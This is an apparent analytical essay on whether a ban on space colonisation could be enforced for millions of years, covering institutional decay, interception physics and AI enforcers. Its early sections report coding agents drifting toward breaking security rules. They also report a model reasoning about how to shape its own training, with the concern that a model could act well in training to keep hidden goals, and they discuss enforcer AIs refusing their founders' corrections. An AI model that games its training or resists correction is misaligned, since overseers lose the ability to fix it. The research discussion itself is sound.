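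Drift can also favour some values over others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a series of 12 programming tasks, with one rule to follow throughout. For example, some rules put speed or convenience ahead of security, and others did the reverse. Comments in the code argued against whichever rule the model had. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were generally much more likely to break a rule that went against security or privacy than one that protected them. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 mini began by following a rule that favoured speed over security, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy.

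A majority vote among copies of GPT-5 mini would not have preserved the rule, because they all drifted the same way. Would-be colonists could exploit this kind of drift. An AI that cared strongly about saving lives might resist bribes and threats for centuries but give way to a shipload of refugees who said they would die if they stayed. To reduce this risk, founders would have to choose enforcers whose other values rarely conflicted with the ban or weren't strong enough to override it.

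People may not notice such changes while they are happening. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift builds up from actions that each look reasonable, and that checks at the end of a task may find it only after much of the work is done. It proposes training a second AI to spot and correct drift during the task. Timing matters for a ban on expansion too, since a check made after a ship has left is of little use.

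These experiments are all short and artificial, and they test instructions given in text rather than goals that a model acquired in training. We can't use them to estimate the hazard rate of an institution with carefully designed AIs, but they show that drift in machines can be systematic and can happen even when the machine has an accurate copy of the goal.

### Machines that protect their goals

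An AI might also try to influence its own training. Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, reported an example in October 2026 in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, sometimes reasoned that its present actions might become training material and so shape later models. It might avoid a bad action, for instance, because training could reinforce it and make similar actions more common. The researchers hadn't prompted this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training. The reasoning was rare, appearing in about one or two of every thousand runs, according to remarks by Apollo that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Misaligned!*.

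GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. A model could behave well during training so that its developers would leave its real goals unchanged, and pursue those goals afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to work out how to earn rewards during training.

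The founders of a ban might at first welcome an enforcer that defended its goals in this way, because it would resist a later government that tried to retrain it to allow colonies. But if its goals had already drifted, it would also resist the founders' corrections. Mowshowitz argues that AIs should generally not resist what their trainers intend, because training starts from imperfect values and developers need to be able to fix them. A ban that has to outlast its founders can't rely on this policy forever, since anyone who gained control of the training could then repeal it. The enforcers would have to accept corrections while the founders were still testing them and refuse corrections after that, and somebody would have to judge when the testing was over.

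Early choices may persist even without any such defence. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence the behaviour of much more powerful models later. Developers don't intend their guidelines to last that long. OpenAI, for example, says its own apply zero to three months ahead. If the argument is right, a hasty definition of "expansion" built into the first enforcers could survive several attempts to improve it.

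### Whether goals can eventually be preserved

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the writer Brian Tomasik considers whether any civilisation could permanently stop its goals from drifting. One reason for optimism, which he takes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, is that any agent that plans ahead has a reason to protect its goals. An agent that loves books, for example, would not want to be turned into one that burns them, because its future self would then destroy what it now values. People already try to preserve their goals with marriage vows and company charters. Digital minds could also copy themselves or return to an earlier state, which people can't do.

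Tomasik also compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around at random for long enough may fall into the hole, and will then stay there unless something knocks it out. Similarly, a civilisation might drift for a very long time before it learned to preserve its goals, and then keep them indefinitely.

His first reason for doubt is that a society may have no single set of goals to preserve. Its policies come from many people and organisations that want different things, and even one human brain contains competing impulses. If influence shifts between these groups, policy can change even if no individual does. Investors who never alter their values, for example, still gain or lose power as some investments do better than others. In a passage Tomasik quotes, Hanson expects competition and shifts of influence to change the overall mix of values even if AIs keep theirs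 in protected modules.

A ban under one authority partly avoids this problem. The authority can let all its citizens' other goals change as long as it keeps one rule, which is far easier to write down than everything a society cares about. But the authority itself must not become a coalition of groups with shifting influence, as most large governments are.

Software also makes goals easier to change. Human values have stayed within certain limits partly because human brains are similar and evolve slowly, whereas a programmer can rewrite an AI in an afternoon. AIs that improve themselves add another danger. Tomasik cites an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if an AI changes itself a billion times without proving each change safe, and each change carries a separate risk of corrupting its goals, its goals will almost certainly be corrupted. It would have at least an even chance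 of keeping them only if the risk from each change were no more than about 7 in 10 billion. Tomasik doubts that such proofs will be practical for AIs that learn the way today's systems do.

This argument applies less strongly to a ban than to more ambitious projects. An enforcer that faces no rivals and no new technology has little reason to improve itself, so it might make a thousand changes instead of a billion. It could then tolerate a risk of about 7 in 10,000 per change. But it has to keep changing while rivals exist or technology is still advancing, and it would make most of its changes when it had the least experience.

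Tomasik leans towards thinking that permanent goal preservation is hard, but considers it very unclear whether a civilisation will ever manage it. One of his arguments is that it would be surprising if, of all the forms of life in Earth's history, the humans of this century were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. This is a good reason to doubt that our present values will last, but a weaker reason to doubt that some later civilisation could preserve a single rule.

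Drift could end a ban on expansion permanently, because the ban can't be restored once colonists have escaped beyond recall. The enforcer therefore has to perfect its safeguards before that happens. If it has a 1% chance per century of learning to preserve its goals permanently, and a 2% chance per century of drifting so far that it lets colonists leave, it has only about a one in three chance of succeeding in time. Tomasik expects a great deal of drift before any civilisation learns to preserve its goals, so even a successful enforcer might preserve a version of the ban that its founders never intended.

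## How an enforcer's abilities decay

A government can remain fully committed to a ban on expansion and still lose the ability to enforce it, because governments can decay as old software does. Each new rule, office or piece of equipment can conflict with those already there. A patrol service with 10 procedures has 45 pairs that might conflict, while one with 1,000 has almost 500,000. Eventually officials would rather add another exception than attempt even a small reform.

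### Clutter without competitors

Hanson argues that only competition has reliably cleared this clutter away. Old empires, firms and computer programs rarely become simple again; rivals with simpler, more flexible designs replace them. *Will World Government Rot?* does mention that the emperor Justinian simplified the Roman legal code and Napoleon later adapted the result. Programmers can also streamline a large program, but that usually only postpones its replacement. A secure civilisation-wide government would have no rivals to replace it, so its clutter could pile up for as long as it lasted.

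Rules pile up even in countries with elections and a free press. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of the US Code, the collection of permanent federal laws, at about 33 million words. In the 1980s the Department of Justice tried to count the federal crimes and gave up after two years. The Federal Reserve still has to report every year on a one-dollar coin programme that had ended by 2016, and for over a decade it has used these reports to recommend abolishing the requirement. In 2014 Congress eliminated 48 reporting requirements and created 70 new ones. Ho and colleagues mainly blame incentives, because legislators gain more from passing new laws than from maintaining old ones, and no institution has the job of finding rules that no longer work.

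Yet the same researchers helped to remove many rules without a rival government. They searched San Francisco's legal code with an AI tool and reviewed the results with the city attorney's office. The resulting ordinance, more than 350 pages long, eliminated about a third of the city's reporting requirements. This is some evidence against Hanson's view, but requirements to write reports that nobody reads are among the easiest rules to abolish. San Francisco can also compare itself with neighbouring cities, which a world government could not do.

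Clearing out old rules could also endanger a ban. If nobody had tried to leave for 50,000 years, the rules for intercepting starships would look as obsolete as the coin report, and a reformer removing every rule nobody had used recently might well start with them.

### A patrol service in a long peace

Hanson asks how incompetent a military would become if it had a secure budget and no war for a million years. A patrol service that enforced a ban might be in a similar position. If somebody tried to leave only once every thousand years and officers served for 30 years, more than 30 generations of officers would retire between attempts. New officers could learn from manuals, but not from anyone who had dealt with an attempt.

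The United States lost a technical skill in this way in little more than a decade. Until 1989 a plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads. When the government began refurbishing the warheads around 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the resulting problems had delayed the project by about a year and cost nearly $70 million. Engineers first tried to repeat the old process and failed. According to an account from the Los Alamos laboratory, the process had depended on an impurity that the original workers didn't know about and that modern cleaning methods removed.

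So for years the country had maintained warheads containing a material that nobody fully understood. It discovered that it had lost the skill only when it needed more of the material, and it recovered the skill because it still had money and capable scientists. A patrol service might keep its interceptors working for 10,000 years by replacing each worn part with an exact copy. If one ingredient ran out, the service might not know which substitutes were safe.

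The leaders might not hear about such problems. If each of ten levels of management passes on 90% of the problems it learns of, only about 35% reach the top. In Hanson's UFO scenario, officials on the distant expedition send home regular, positive reports however badly things are going. In 2014 the US Air Force found that about 90 missile-launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Commanders had pressed officers hard to get perfect scores, and because of the cheating, nobody could judge the officers' skill from the results.

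Officials may also be afraid to act on what they know. Hanson imagines that the expedition's officials keep the weapons ready but dread making a big decision and prefer to wait until the right choice is obvious. An officer who destroys a harmless ship will face an inquiry, but one who asks for further study probably won't. During a year-long study, a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light will cover about 20 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

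When attempts to leave are rare, it is also hard to take alarms seriously. If the sensors raise ten false alarms a day and somebody tries to leave once a century, there will be 365,000 false alarms for every real one. A safeguard that is rarely needed can also stop working without anyone noticing. In the 1860s the British navy replaced the lemon juice that had protected its sailors from scurvy with West Indian lime juice, which contains much less vitamin C. Few crews depended on the juice by then, because steamships had shortened most voyages. The mistake did little obvious harm until scurvy crippled an Arctic expedition in 1875–76.

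Unannounced drills would help with all these problems. But officials who expect to do badly have a reason to make the drills easy, and if a drill uses a real starship, would-be escapers could steal it.

To stop a ship, the service has to spot it, report it, decide what to do and intercept it. The ship gets away if any of these steps fails, for example if an officer refuses to fire a working weapon. For the service to fail only once in a billion attempts, each step must be at least that reliable, unless it has an independent backup.

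### Do old institutions fail more often?

If institutions rot, old ones should be more likely to fail than young ones. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in records of 324 premodern states, using methods normally used to study deaths among living things or failures in machines. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it was founded, then levelled off. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

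The rise is consistent with rot, but Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including growing complexity, environmental damage, inequality and institutions that exploit most of the population. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) notes that the end of a state in these records may be only a change of dynasty or of political form, such as Rome's change from republic to empire, and a ban could survive either. Kemp also mentions an earlier study of 42 ancient empires, in which an empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end as one that had lasted 20.

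It is also unclear why the risk levels off. Individual states may stop decaying after two centuries, or each may keep getting weaker while the most fragile ones disappear, so that the average risk among the survivors stays about the same. A ban would have a much better chance of lasting if the first explanation were right. Some states lasted far longer than usual, but Tim Lenton, one of the researchers, says they had to reinvent themselves to do so. A government that reinvented itself might not keep the ban.

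Signs of decay may appear before an institution fails. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes the Pueblo societies of North America, which had crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. A government could check its patrol service for slowing recovery by recording how long the service takes to return to full strength after each failed drill.

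Other researchers think decline speeds up rather than levelling off. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, modelled the territory of fourteen empires with the equation

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

where x is the empire's territory, t is the time since its peak (negative before the peak), r sets how fast it expands at first, and α is the rate at which the burden of running it grows. For Britain, α is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles roughly every ten years. The Colonial Service grew almost as fast, from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

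The model's close fit to all fourteen empires is weak evidence that administration brought them down. The equation always produces a rise, a single peak and a fall, and the researchers applied it to empires that had already risen and fallen. They also removed some sudden changes from the records as probable errors. One of their examples is Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, but Brazil did become independent in 1822. The same curve fits Nazi Germany, which fell because other countries defeated it.

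A ban on expansion could create internal conflict. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates 3,000 years of Eurasian history. In the simulation, each state has a class of warriors whose numbers keep growing after the state can no longer expand, and they compete for limited wealth until the state splits in a civil war. A civilisation that had banned expansion could avoid this by controlling its population, and it might not have a hereditary warrior class. But if it did split, neither side could spare many ships to guard the border.

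Companies show less sign of ageing than states do. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within about ten years, and a company's age made almost no difference to its chance of disappearing in a given year. However, 45% of these "deaths" were mergers or acquisitions, and only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. The pattern may also not hold for very old companies. At a constant death rate of about 10% a year, fewer than one company in 100 million should reach 200 years, but several companies in Japan and Europe are older than that. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 to 2006.

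*The End of the Corporate Life Cycle* (Loderer and Waelchli, 2013) found that the risk of failure or takeover fell with age among 10,219 listed American firms. The risk could be up to 35% lower for a 25-year-old firm than for a five-year-old one. In troubled industries, though, older firms were more likely to fail financially. Loderer and Waelchli had expected this because older firms specialise in what they do best, which leaves them more exposed when conditions change.

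That exception fits Hanson's account better than the overall trend does. An organisation can do well for decades while losing its ability to do anything but its current work, and the loss shows only when it has to change. Hanson also cites research showing that older firms grow more slowly, so a firm may decay without becoming more likely to disappear.

All these states and firms had rivals, and rivals tend to destroy or take over weakened institutions. A world government could become far weaker than any of them and remain in power, because nobody could replace it. Its patrols might therefore be useless for thousands of years before the government fell.

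### Old programs that still run

Decay is easier to measure in software, because programmers often keep a record of every change. In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Stephen Eick and colleagues analysed more than 15 years of changes to a telephone switching system's software. They found mixed but overall persuasive evidence that the code had become harder to change. In a 2013 study that Hanson cites, Clemente Izurieta and James Bieman examined three successful programs as they aged. They found that dependencies between the parts kept growing, which made the programs harder to test and adapt, but that the underlying designs they examined remained intact.

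The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, whose argument Hanson summarises in *Why Does Software Rot?*, doubts that software has to rot. He thinks that programs such as the operating system Linux and the web server Apache have become more flexible with age. Linux began on one type of personal computer and now runs much of the internet, and Apache takes its name from the many patches in its code. Hanson replies that these programs have kept the same architecture, the part of a system that nobody can change without changing much of the rest. They last because their architecture still suits the problem they solve. When a problem calls for a different architecture, people usually have to start again.

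This exchange is fairly encouraging for a ban. Once technology stops advancing, the problem of stopping ships might stay the same for millions of years, and a well-designed patrol service could keep its basic structure. But Linux and Apache have always had competitors, so they don't show that software can stay healthy without competition. If somebody found a new way to leave, the government might have to build a new service from scratch while relying on the old one.

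### How quickly a rising risk adds up

Suppose one group tries to escape each year, and each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If nothing else can end the ban, it has a 50% chance of ending within about 690 million years.

Now suppose that rot makes the chance of success double every 10,000 years. If h₀ is the chance at the start and D is the doubling time in years, the median life is

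T = D × log₂(1 + (ln 2)²/(h₀D))

which comes to about 156,000 years. By then, the chance that an attempt succeeds has risen to about 1 in 21,000. The table shows how much depends on the way the chance rises.

| How the chance of success changes | Median life of the ban |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in a billion | 690 million years |
| Rises by 1 in a billion every 10,000 years | 3.7 million years |
| Doubles every 100,000 years | 1.2 million years |
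| Doubles every 10,000 years for 100,000 years, then stays constant | 760,000 years |
| Doubles every 10,000 years without limit | 156,000 years |

Better enforcement at the start adds little to how long an enforcer lasts if its chance of failure keeps doubling. An enforcer a thousand times as good, with an initial failure rate of one in a trillion, would last only about 100,000 years longer. With the original failure rate, a median life of a million years requires a doubling time of about 80,000 years. The founders would therefore gain more from slowing the decay than from starting with better weapons.

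*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) finds a similar effect in a model of civilisations that destroy themselves. For example, if a civilisation's median life is 600 years when the number of actors able to destroy it stays constant, the median falls to about 190 years when that number grows by 1% a year.

The doubling time in this example is an assumption. The studies of states suggest that risk rises and then levels off, but they cover centuries rather than hundreds of thousands of years, and they measure how often states end, not how often their patrols fail.

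### When the escapers decay too

The calculation also assumes that one group tries to leave every year, but the people who want to leave may lose the ability to do so too. A starship needs engineers, factories, fuel and knowledge of earlier designs, and all of these could disappear in 100,000 years. The ban could then outlive its enforcement because nobody would be able to leave.

If attempts became half as frequent every 10,000 years while their chance of success doubled over the same period, the two effects would cancel out and the ban's median life would still be 690 million years. If the chance of success grew at that rate but attempts became half as frequent every 5,000 years, the chance that anyone would ever escape would be about 1 in 70,000. If attempts took 20,000 years to become half as frequent, the ban's median life would be about 290,000 years.

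The enforcer's skills may well decay faster than the escapers', because it has to keep them all the time, whereas the escapers need only one group that still has them. If 999 groups out of 1,000 forget how to build a starship, the last one can still leave. Different groups can also try different methods and learn from each other's failures, while the patrol service has no competitor to learn from. And a civilisation that loses spaceflight may rediscover it 50,000 years later, when the patrols are no longer ready.

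Destroying a ship may be easier than building one, which would give the government an advantage. Hanson thinks even the decayed government in his UFO scenario, which may not understand human communications, probably has a weapon that would work if somebody pressed the button.

A decayed government could plausibly still enforce the ban with a simple weapon that had a simple task, such as destroying anything that crosses a certain line. It seems less likely that it could pick out a colony ship from thousands of permitted flights. The government could prepare for its own decay by banning all flights beyond a certain distance, so that its patrols needed less judgement. Somebody or something would still have to keep the weapon and its sensors working for millions of years.

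### Copies, resets and proofs

Patrols would be software in the machine-run institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, so their skills wouldn't be lost when people died. But exact copying wouldn't stop those skills from decaying if people kept changing the software to suit new circumstances.

Periodically restoring the service to its original condition would undo some of this decay. In the example where the chance of success doubles every 10,000 years, a reset every 50,000 years would raise the ban's median life from 156,000 years to about 78 million years, and a reset every 10,000 years would raise it to about 480 million.

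However, resetting a patrol erases what it has learned about new kinds of ship, along with its bad habits. The institution could store that knowledge in the briefing it gives each fresh copy, but the briefing might then become as cluttered as the old software. If factories change their chip designs, programmers also have to write an adapter for the old program, and later perhaps an adapter for the adapter. Resets would therefore work best once technology had stopped changing, and less well while escapers were still inventing new ships.

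Machine-checked proofs could make the remaining changes safer. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never writing to the wrong part of its memory. AI can now write many of these proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes an invalid proof, because the checker will reject it. The checker is a small program that people have also verified.

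Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, finding bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. That is too much for anyone to read, but the proofs can be trusted unread if the checker is sound and they are about the right property.

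An enforcer could require a proof for every software update, showing, for example, that the update would never let a patrol ship ignore an alarm. But RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software") reports that each of Anthropic's proofs covers only particular properties, inputs and assumptions. The proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time in a simplified model of Linux. A proof about a sensor's software couldn't show that the sensor would detect a kind of ship nobody had imagined.

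Proofs also do little to stop complexity from growing. Officials could keep adding exceptions to the property the software had to satisfy, just as they add exceptions to laws. Staff might even understand the system less, since they would have little reason to study code that always passed the check. Still, proofs would remove one of the main dangers of a cluttered system, that a small change in one place breaks something important in another.

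### A government that doesn't rot

Hanson has since warned that a competent world government might be worse than a decaying one. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose the goals and betting markets help select the policies most likely to achieve them. If it worked as well as he hopes, larger governments would become practical, perhaps including a world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world government that aims to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while cultural drift caused its comfortable population to shrink towards extinction.

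Competent enforcement would keep the chance of an escape low, but a ban can't last longer than the civilisation that enforces it. If a population of 10 billion halved every century, nobody would be left after about 3,300 years. To keep the ban for a million years, the government would need to care about sustaining its population as well as staying in power.

It would also need a good measure of success. If the betting markets used the number of recorded escapes, a policy of switching off half the sensors might do very well, because the government would record fewer escapes.

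In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that competence could make cultural decay worse. Past governments were too weak to run most areas of life, which left room for the competition that kept cultural drift in check. A stronger government could manage with much less competition. Hanson expects some places to use better government to decline faster and others to use it to recover. He thinks this variety would be useful in the long run because the places that chose well would come out ahead. If a single government allowed no colonies and chose badly, there would be no other places to come out ahead.

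## Whether departures can be detected and stopped

Even a loyal and competent government has to physically stop ships. It can act before launch, during the voyage or after the settlers arrive, and its chances at each stage depend on energy, speed and distance.

### Hiding a launch

A ship of 1,000 tonnes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

E = ½mv² = ½ × 10⁶ kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules

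which is about what the whole world now uses in nine months. Real engines would need more and would give off the difference as heat, which telescopes could detect. Nobody on Earth could collect that much energy in secret today.

The ship's energy use would be easier to hide in a civilisation that had spread around its own star. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If a civilisation used a millionth of that, the ship would need only as much energy as the civilisation used in about 1.2 seconds. Smugglers could store that much over several years by drawing slightly more power than they declared.

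They might also need far less. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) consider how small a replicator could be, where a replicator is a machine that can build copies of itself from the rock it finds. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design that would have needed 500 years to copy itself, but their working figure is 30 grams. They argue partly from acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can still grow into an oak that produces more acorns. The data the machine needed would weigh no more than a few grams.

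A replicator also has to slow down when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fixed launcher, such as a magnetic gun or a laser, provides the initial speed, so the probe carries fuel only for braking. The mass at launch is then

m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v/c)/k)

where m₁ is the mass of the replicator, v is its speed, c is the speed of light, and k is about 0.084 for a fusion rocket. At a tenth of light speed, the fuel roughly triples the mass, so a 30-gram replicator weighs about 100 grams at launch. The table gives the energy each craft would need, assuming fusion rockets for the replicators and a power station with an output of one gigawatt.

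| Craft | Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-tonne ship | 10% | 4.5 × 10²⁰ J | World energy use for nine months |
| 1,000-tonne ship | 1% | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ J | World energy use for three days |
| 500-tonne replicator and fuel | 10% | 7.4 × 10²⁰ J | World energy use for 15 months |
| 30-gram replicator and fuel | 10% | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | One power station for 12 hours |
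| 30-gram replicator and fuel | 1% | 1.5 × 10¹¹ J | One power station for three minutes |

If half the energy were wasted, one power station could still launch about 350 of the small probes a year at a tenth of light speed. An enforcer with a 99% chance of stopping each probe would have a 3% chance of stopping all 350.

The launcher would be harder to hide than the energy it uses. If a probe could survive an acceleration 10,000 times that of Earth's gravity, as the electronics in some artillery shells can, a magnetic gun would have to be 4.6 million kilometres long, twelve times the distance to the Moon, to bring it to a tenth of light speed. A gun for 1% of light speed would still be longer than the Earth's circumference. A laser would need no barrel, but it would have to be very powerful and shine on the probe throughout the launch. Patrols might therefore do better to inspect large lasers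 and long structures in space than to look for missing electricity.

A ban will be much easier to enforce if the smallest workable replicator weighs hundreds of tonnes than if it weighs 30 grams. Nobody has built one of either size. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. An acorn is a small natural replicator, but it grows in soil and air, not on an asteroid.

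### Catching a ship

An enforcer that sees a launch at once can fire a laser at the ship. The beam travels ten times as fast as a ship moving at a tenth of light speed, but the enforcer can't redirect it after firing. If the enforcer sees the ship at a distance d, the beam hits the ship 2d/(c − v) after that light left it, where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light.

For a ship one day into its journey, this delay is about five hours. If the ship changed its sideways speed by one metre per second at the start of that delay, it would end up 19 kilometres from where the gunners expected it. For a ship 50 years into its journey, the delay is 11 years, and the same change would move it 350,000 kilometres, almost the distance from the Earth to the Moon. A wider beam would cover more of the possible positions but do less damage to a ship at any of them. Lasers are therefore useful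 mainly in the first days or weeks of a journey.

After that, the enforcer has to send something that can steer. If a ship travelling at speed v has a head start of τ years and the pursuers travel at speed u, they catch it after

t = vτ/(u − v)

years of pursuit. With a 50-year start at 0.10 of light speed and pursuers at 0.12, this comes to 250 years, and they catch the ship 30 light years from home. But the settlers may have reached a star long before then. The last column of the table gives the longest head start that still lets the pursuers catch a ship before it reaches a star 10 light years away.

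| Pursuers' speed (share of light speed) | Years of pursuit after a 50-year start | Distance from home (light years) | Longest head start for a star 10 light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 500 | 55 | 9 years |
| 0.12 | 250 | 30 | 17 years |
| 0.15 | 100 | 15 | 33 years |
| 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 50 years |
| 0.50 | 12.5 | 6 | 80 years |

A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, in 42 years, before pursuers who waited 50 years had set out. Travelling faster helps pursuers a great deal, but a pursuer at half the speed of light needs about 30 times as much energy per kilogram as the ship it is chasing.

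The pursuers could stop the ship by hitting it with a missile. At a speed difference of 2% of the speed of light, a one-kilogram object hits with about the energy of 4,000 tonnes of TNT. Missiles would also be less of a risk to the ban than patrol ships. A patrol crew 30 light years from home, with supplies for 250 years, would have most of what it needed to found a colony itself, whereas a missile without brakes couldn't stop anywhere.

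A missile still has to find its target. A large ship with people on board would give off heat, but a 100-gram probe could coast cold and silent for centuries. If the patrols lost sight of it soon after launch and it then changed course, they would have to search a huge volume of space.

The distances to other stars also change over the life of a long ban. Astronomers expect the star Gliese 710 to pass within about 0.2 light years of the Sun in roughly 1.3 million years. Even at 1% of light speed, a ship could then reach it in about 20 years, so patrols would have far less time to react than before.

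### Attacking a colony

If the settlers arrive, the enforcer can still try to destroy the colony or force it to obey. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that whoever settles a star system first might be able to hold it indefinitely, because defending it would be much easier than conquering it. If so, settlers who reached a star system before the enforcer could escape the ban permanently.

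MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that defenders would have the advantage over an attacker from another star system, but he isn't confident. The attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, and the defenders would probably see them coming long before they arrived. It would also have to aim using information that was years old, while the defenders moved their resources around at random. The defenders could surround their system with dust, which would explode on contact with anything travelling close to the speed of light, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted to capture. That threat wouldn't deter the enforcer of a ban, since it would want the colony gone anyway.

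The same reasoning applies over much shorter distances. In the 2023 interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg says a missile fired at somebody on Mars would take months to arrive, so the target would have months to move.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) analyses a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy, and concludes that defence has a fairly strong advantage if both sides are equally capable and cautious. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who presented this analysis in 2026, emphasises that this advantage depends heavily on preparation. The safest defenders would live in billions of mobile habitats on unpredictable orbits and have a vast network of sensors. A young civilisation clustered around a few planets would be an easy target.

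A new colony would be in that weaker position at first. If it were 10 light years away, the enforcer would see it no sooner than 10 years after its founding. A laser beam could reach it 20 years after the founding at the earliest, and missiles travelling at 12% of light speed would take until about year 93. How much the colonists could build in that time depends on how fast their machines can copy themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that automated machines, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, could take Mercury apart in 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. A colony that grew this fast might be too dispersed to destroy by the time the missiles came, while one using the 1980 replicator wouldn't yet have finished its first copy.

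The attack would also have to be thorough, because one surviving replicator could start the colony again.

The essayist Gwern takes the opposite view of war in space, comparing it to nuclear war, in which fortifications offer little protection. Gwern expects attackers to strike before their targets can react. If that is right, an enforcer might destroy colonies even after they had grown. But a colony could also destroy the enforcer, because the ban would have kept the enforcer's whole population around one star. Each side would have a strong reason to strike first.

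Defenders probably have the advantage once a colony is large and spread out, mainly because attackers must aim at moving targets using old information. The studies of whole galaxies exaggerate this advantage for nearby stars, where the information would be ten years old rather than millions. Whoever enforces a ban therefore has perhaps a few decades to undo a failure if replicators are fast, and perhaps centuries if they are slow.

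### The case for expanding first

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a dominant institution may have to prevent unauthorised space travel, because anyone who left could build a civilisation that eventually threatened it. They add that this danger would probably disappear if the institution had already sent out its own settlers and controlled all the resources within reach, because escapees would find every star occupied and the defenders would have the advantage.

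The enforcer of a ban on expansion faces a dilemma. If it stays at home, it has to keep all of the about 10,000 stars within 100 light years empty for as long as the ban lasts. If it settles them, it makes escape much harder, but it breaks the ban itself and replaces it with a monopoly on expansion.

Whether the founders would mind a monopoly depends on why they wanted the ban. If they feared independent rivals, they might prefer a monopoly to an empty neighbourhood. If they feared that distant settlements would develop strange values, a monopoly would bring about what they feared. If they wanted to leave the galaxy untouched, it would defeat their purpose entirely.

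Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that goals could survive even a very wide expansion. Each expedition would carry the same carefully preserved goals, and if two branches later disagreed about how to apply them, they would follow a procedure chosen before they separated. This depends on the same solution to value drift as the rest of their proposal, but the solution would have to work in many places at once. During the expansion, the outposts at its edge would have the most empty space in front of them and the least supervision.

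It would be hard to say when the enforcer's expansion was complete. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could eventually reach about 116 million galaxies, and that launching them would use less energy than the Sun emits in an hour. An enforcer that settled only the Milky Way would therefore leave many other galaxies open, though escapees would need much tougher probes to reach them.

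### Sentries at other stars

An enforcer might try to get some of the benefits without sending settlers, by placing unmanned weapons at nearby stars. A ship is easiest to see when it brakes. Wiblin argues that an invading fleet's exhaust would give it away for thousands of years as it slowed down. A sentry at the star could hardly miss a 1,000-tonne ship that used a fusion rocket to brake from a tenth of light speed over a year, because the ship would release about 7 trillion watts, more than a third of the world's present energy use.

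A 100-gram probe braking in the same way would release about 700 kilowatts, roughly the power of 300 electric kettles. It might not even need a rocket, as Armstrong and Sandberg mention magnetic sails, which would slow a probe by pushing against the magnetic field around it. Sentries would therefore work best against large ships, which are also the easiest to stop at launch.

Sentries would also leave more distant stars unwatched. If the enforcer guarded every star within 100 light years, a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach unguarded stars in about 1,000 years. Guarding twice the distance would take roughly eight times as many sentries.

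Like Hanson's expedition to Earth, the sentries might become colonies themselves if they could make their own spare parts. If they couldn't, they would depend on flights from home. But here the enforcer has to trust thousands of outposts. If each sentry lasts 10,000 years, maintaining 10,000 of them takes an average of one launch a year, and smugglers could use any of these flights.

A simple formula shows when the sentries are worth having. The total chance per year that somebody founds a lasting colony is roughly

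h = e(1 − q) + Ns

where e is the chance that a ship gets past the patrols at home, q is the share of those ships that the sentries stop, N is the number of sentries, and s is the chance that any one sentry founds a colony of its own. Suppose there are 10,000 sentries, which stop 99% of the ships that reach them, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of founding a colony.

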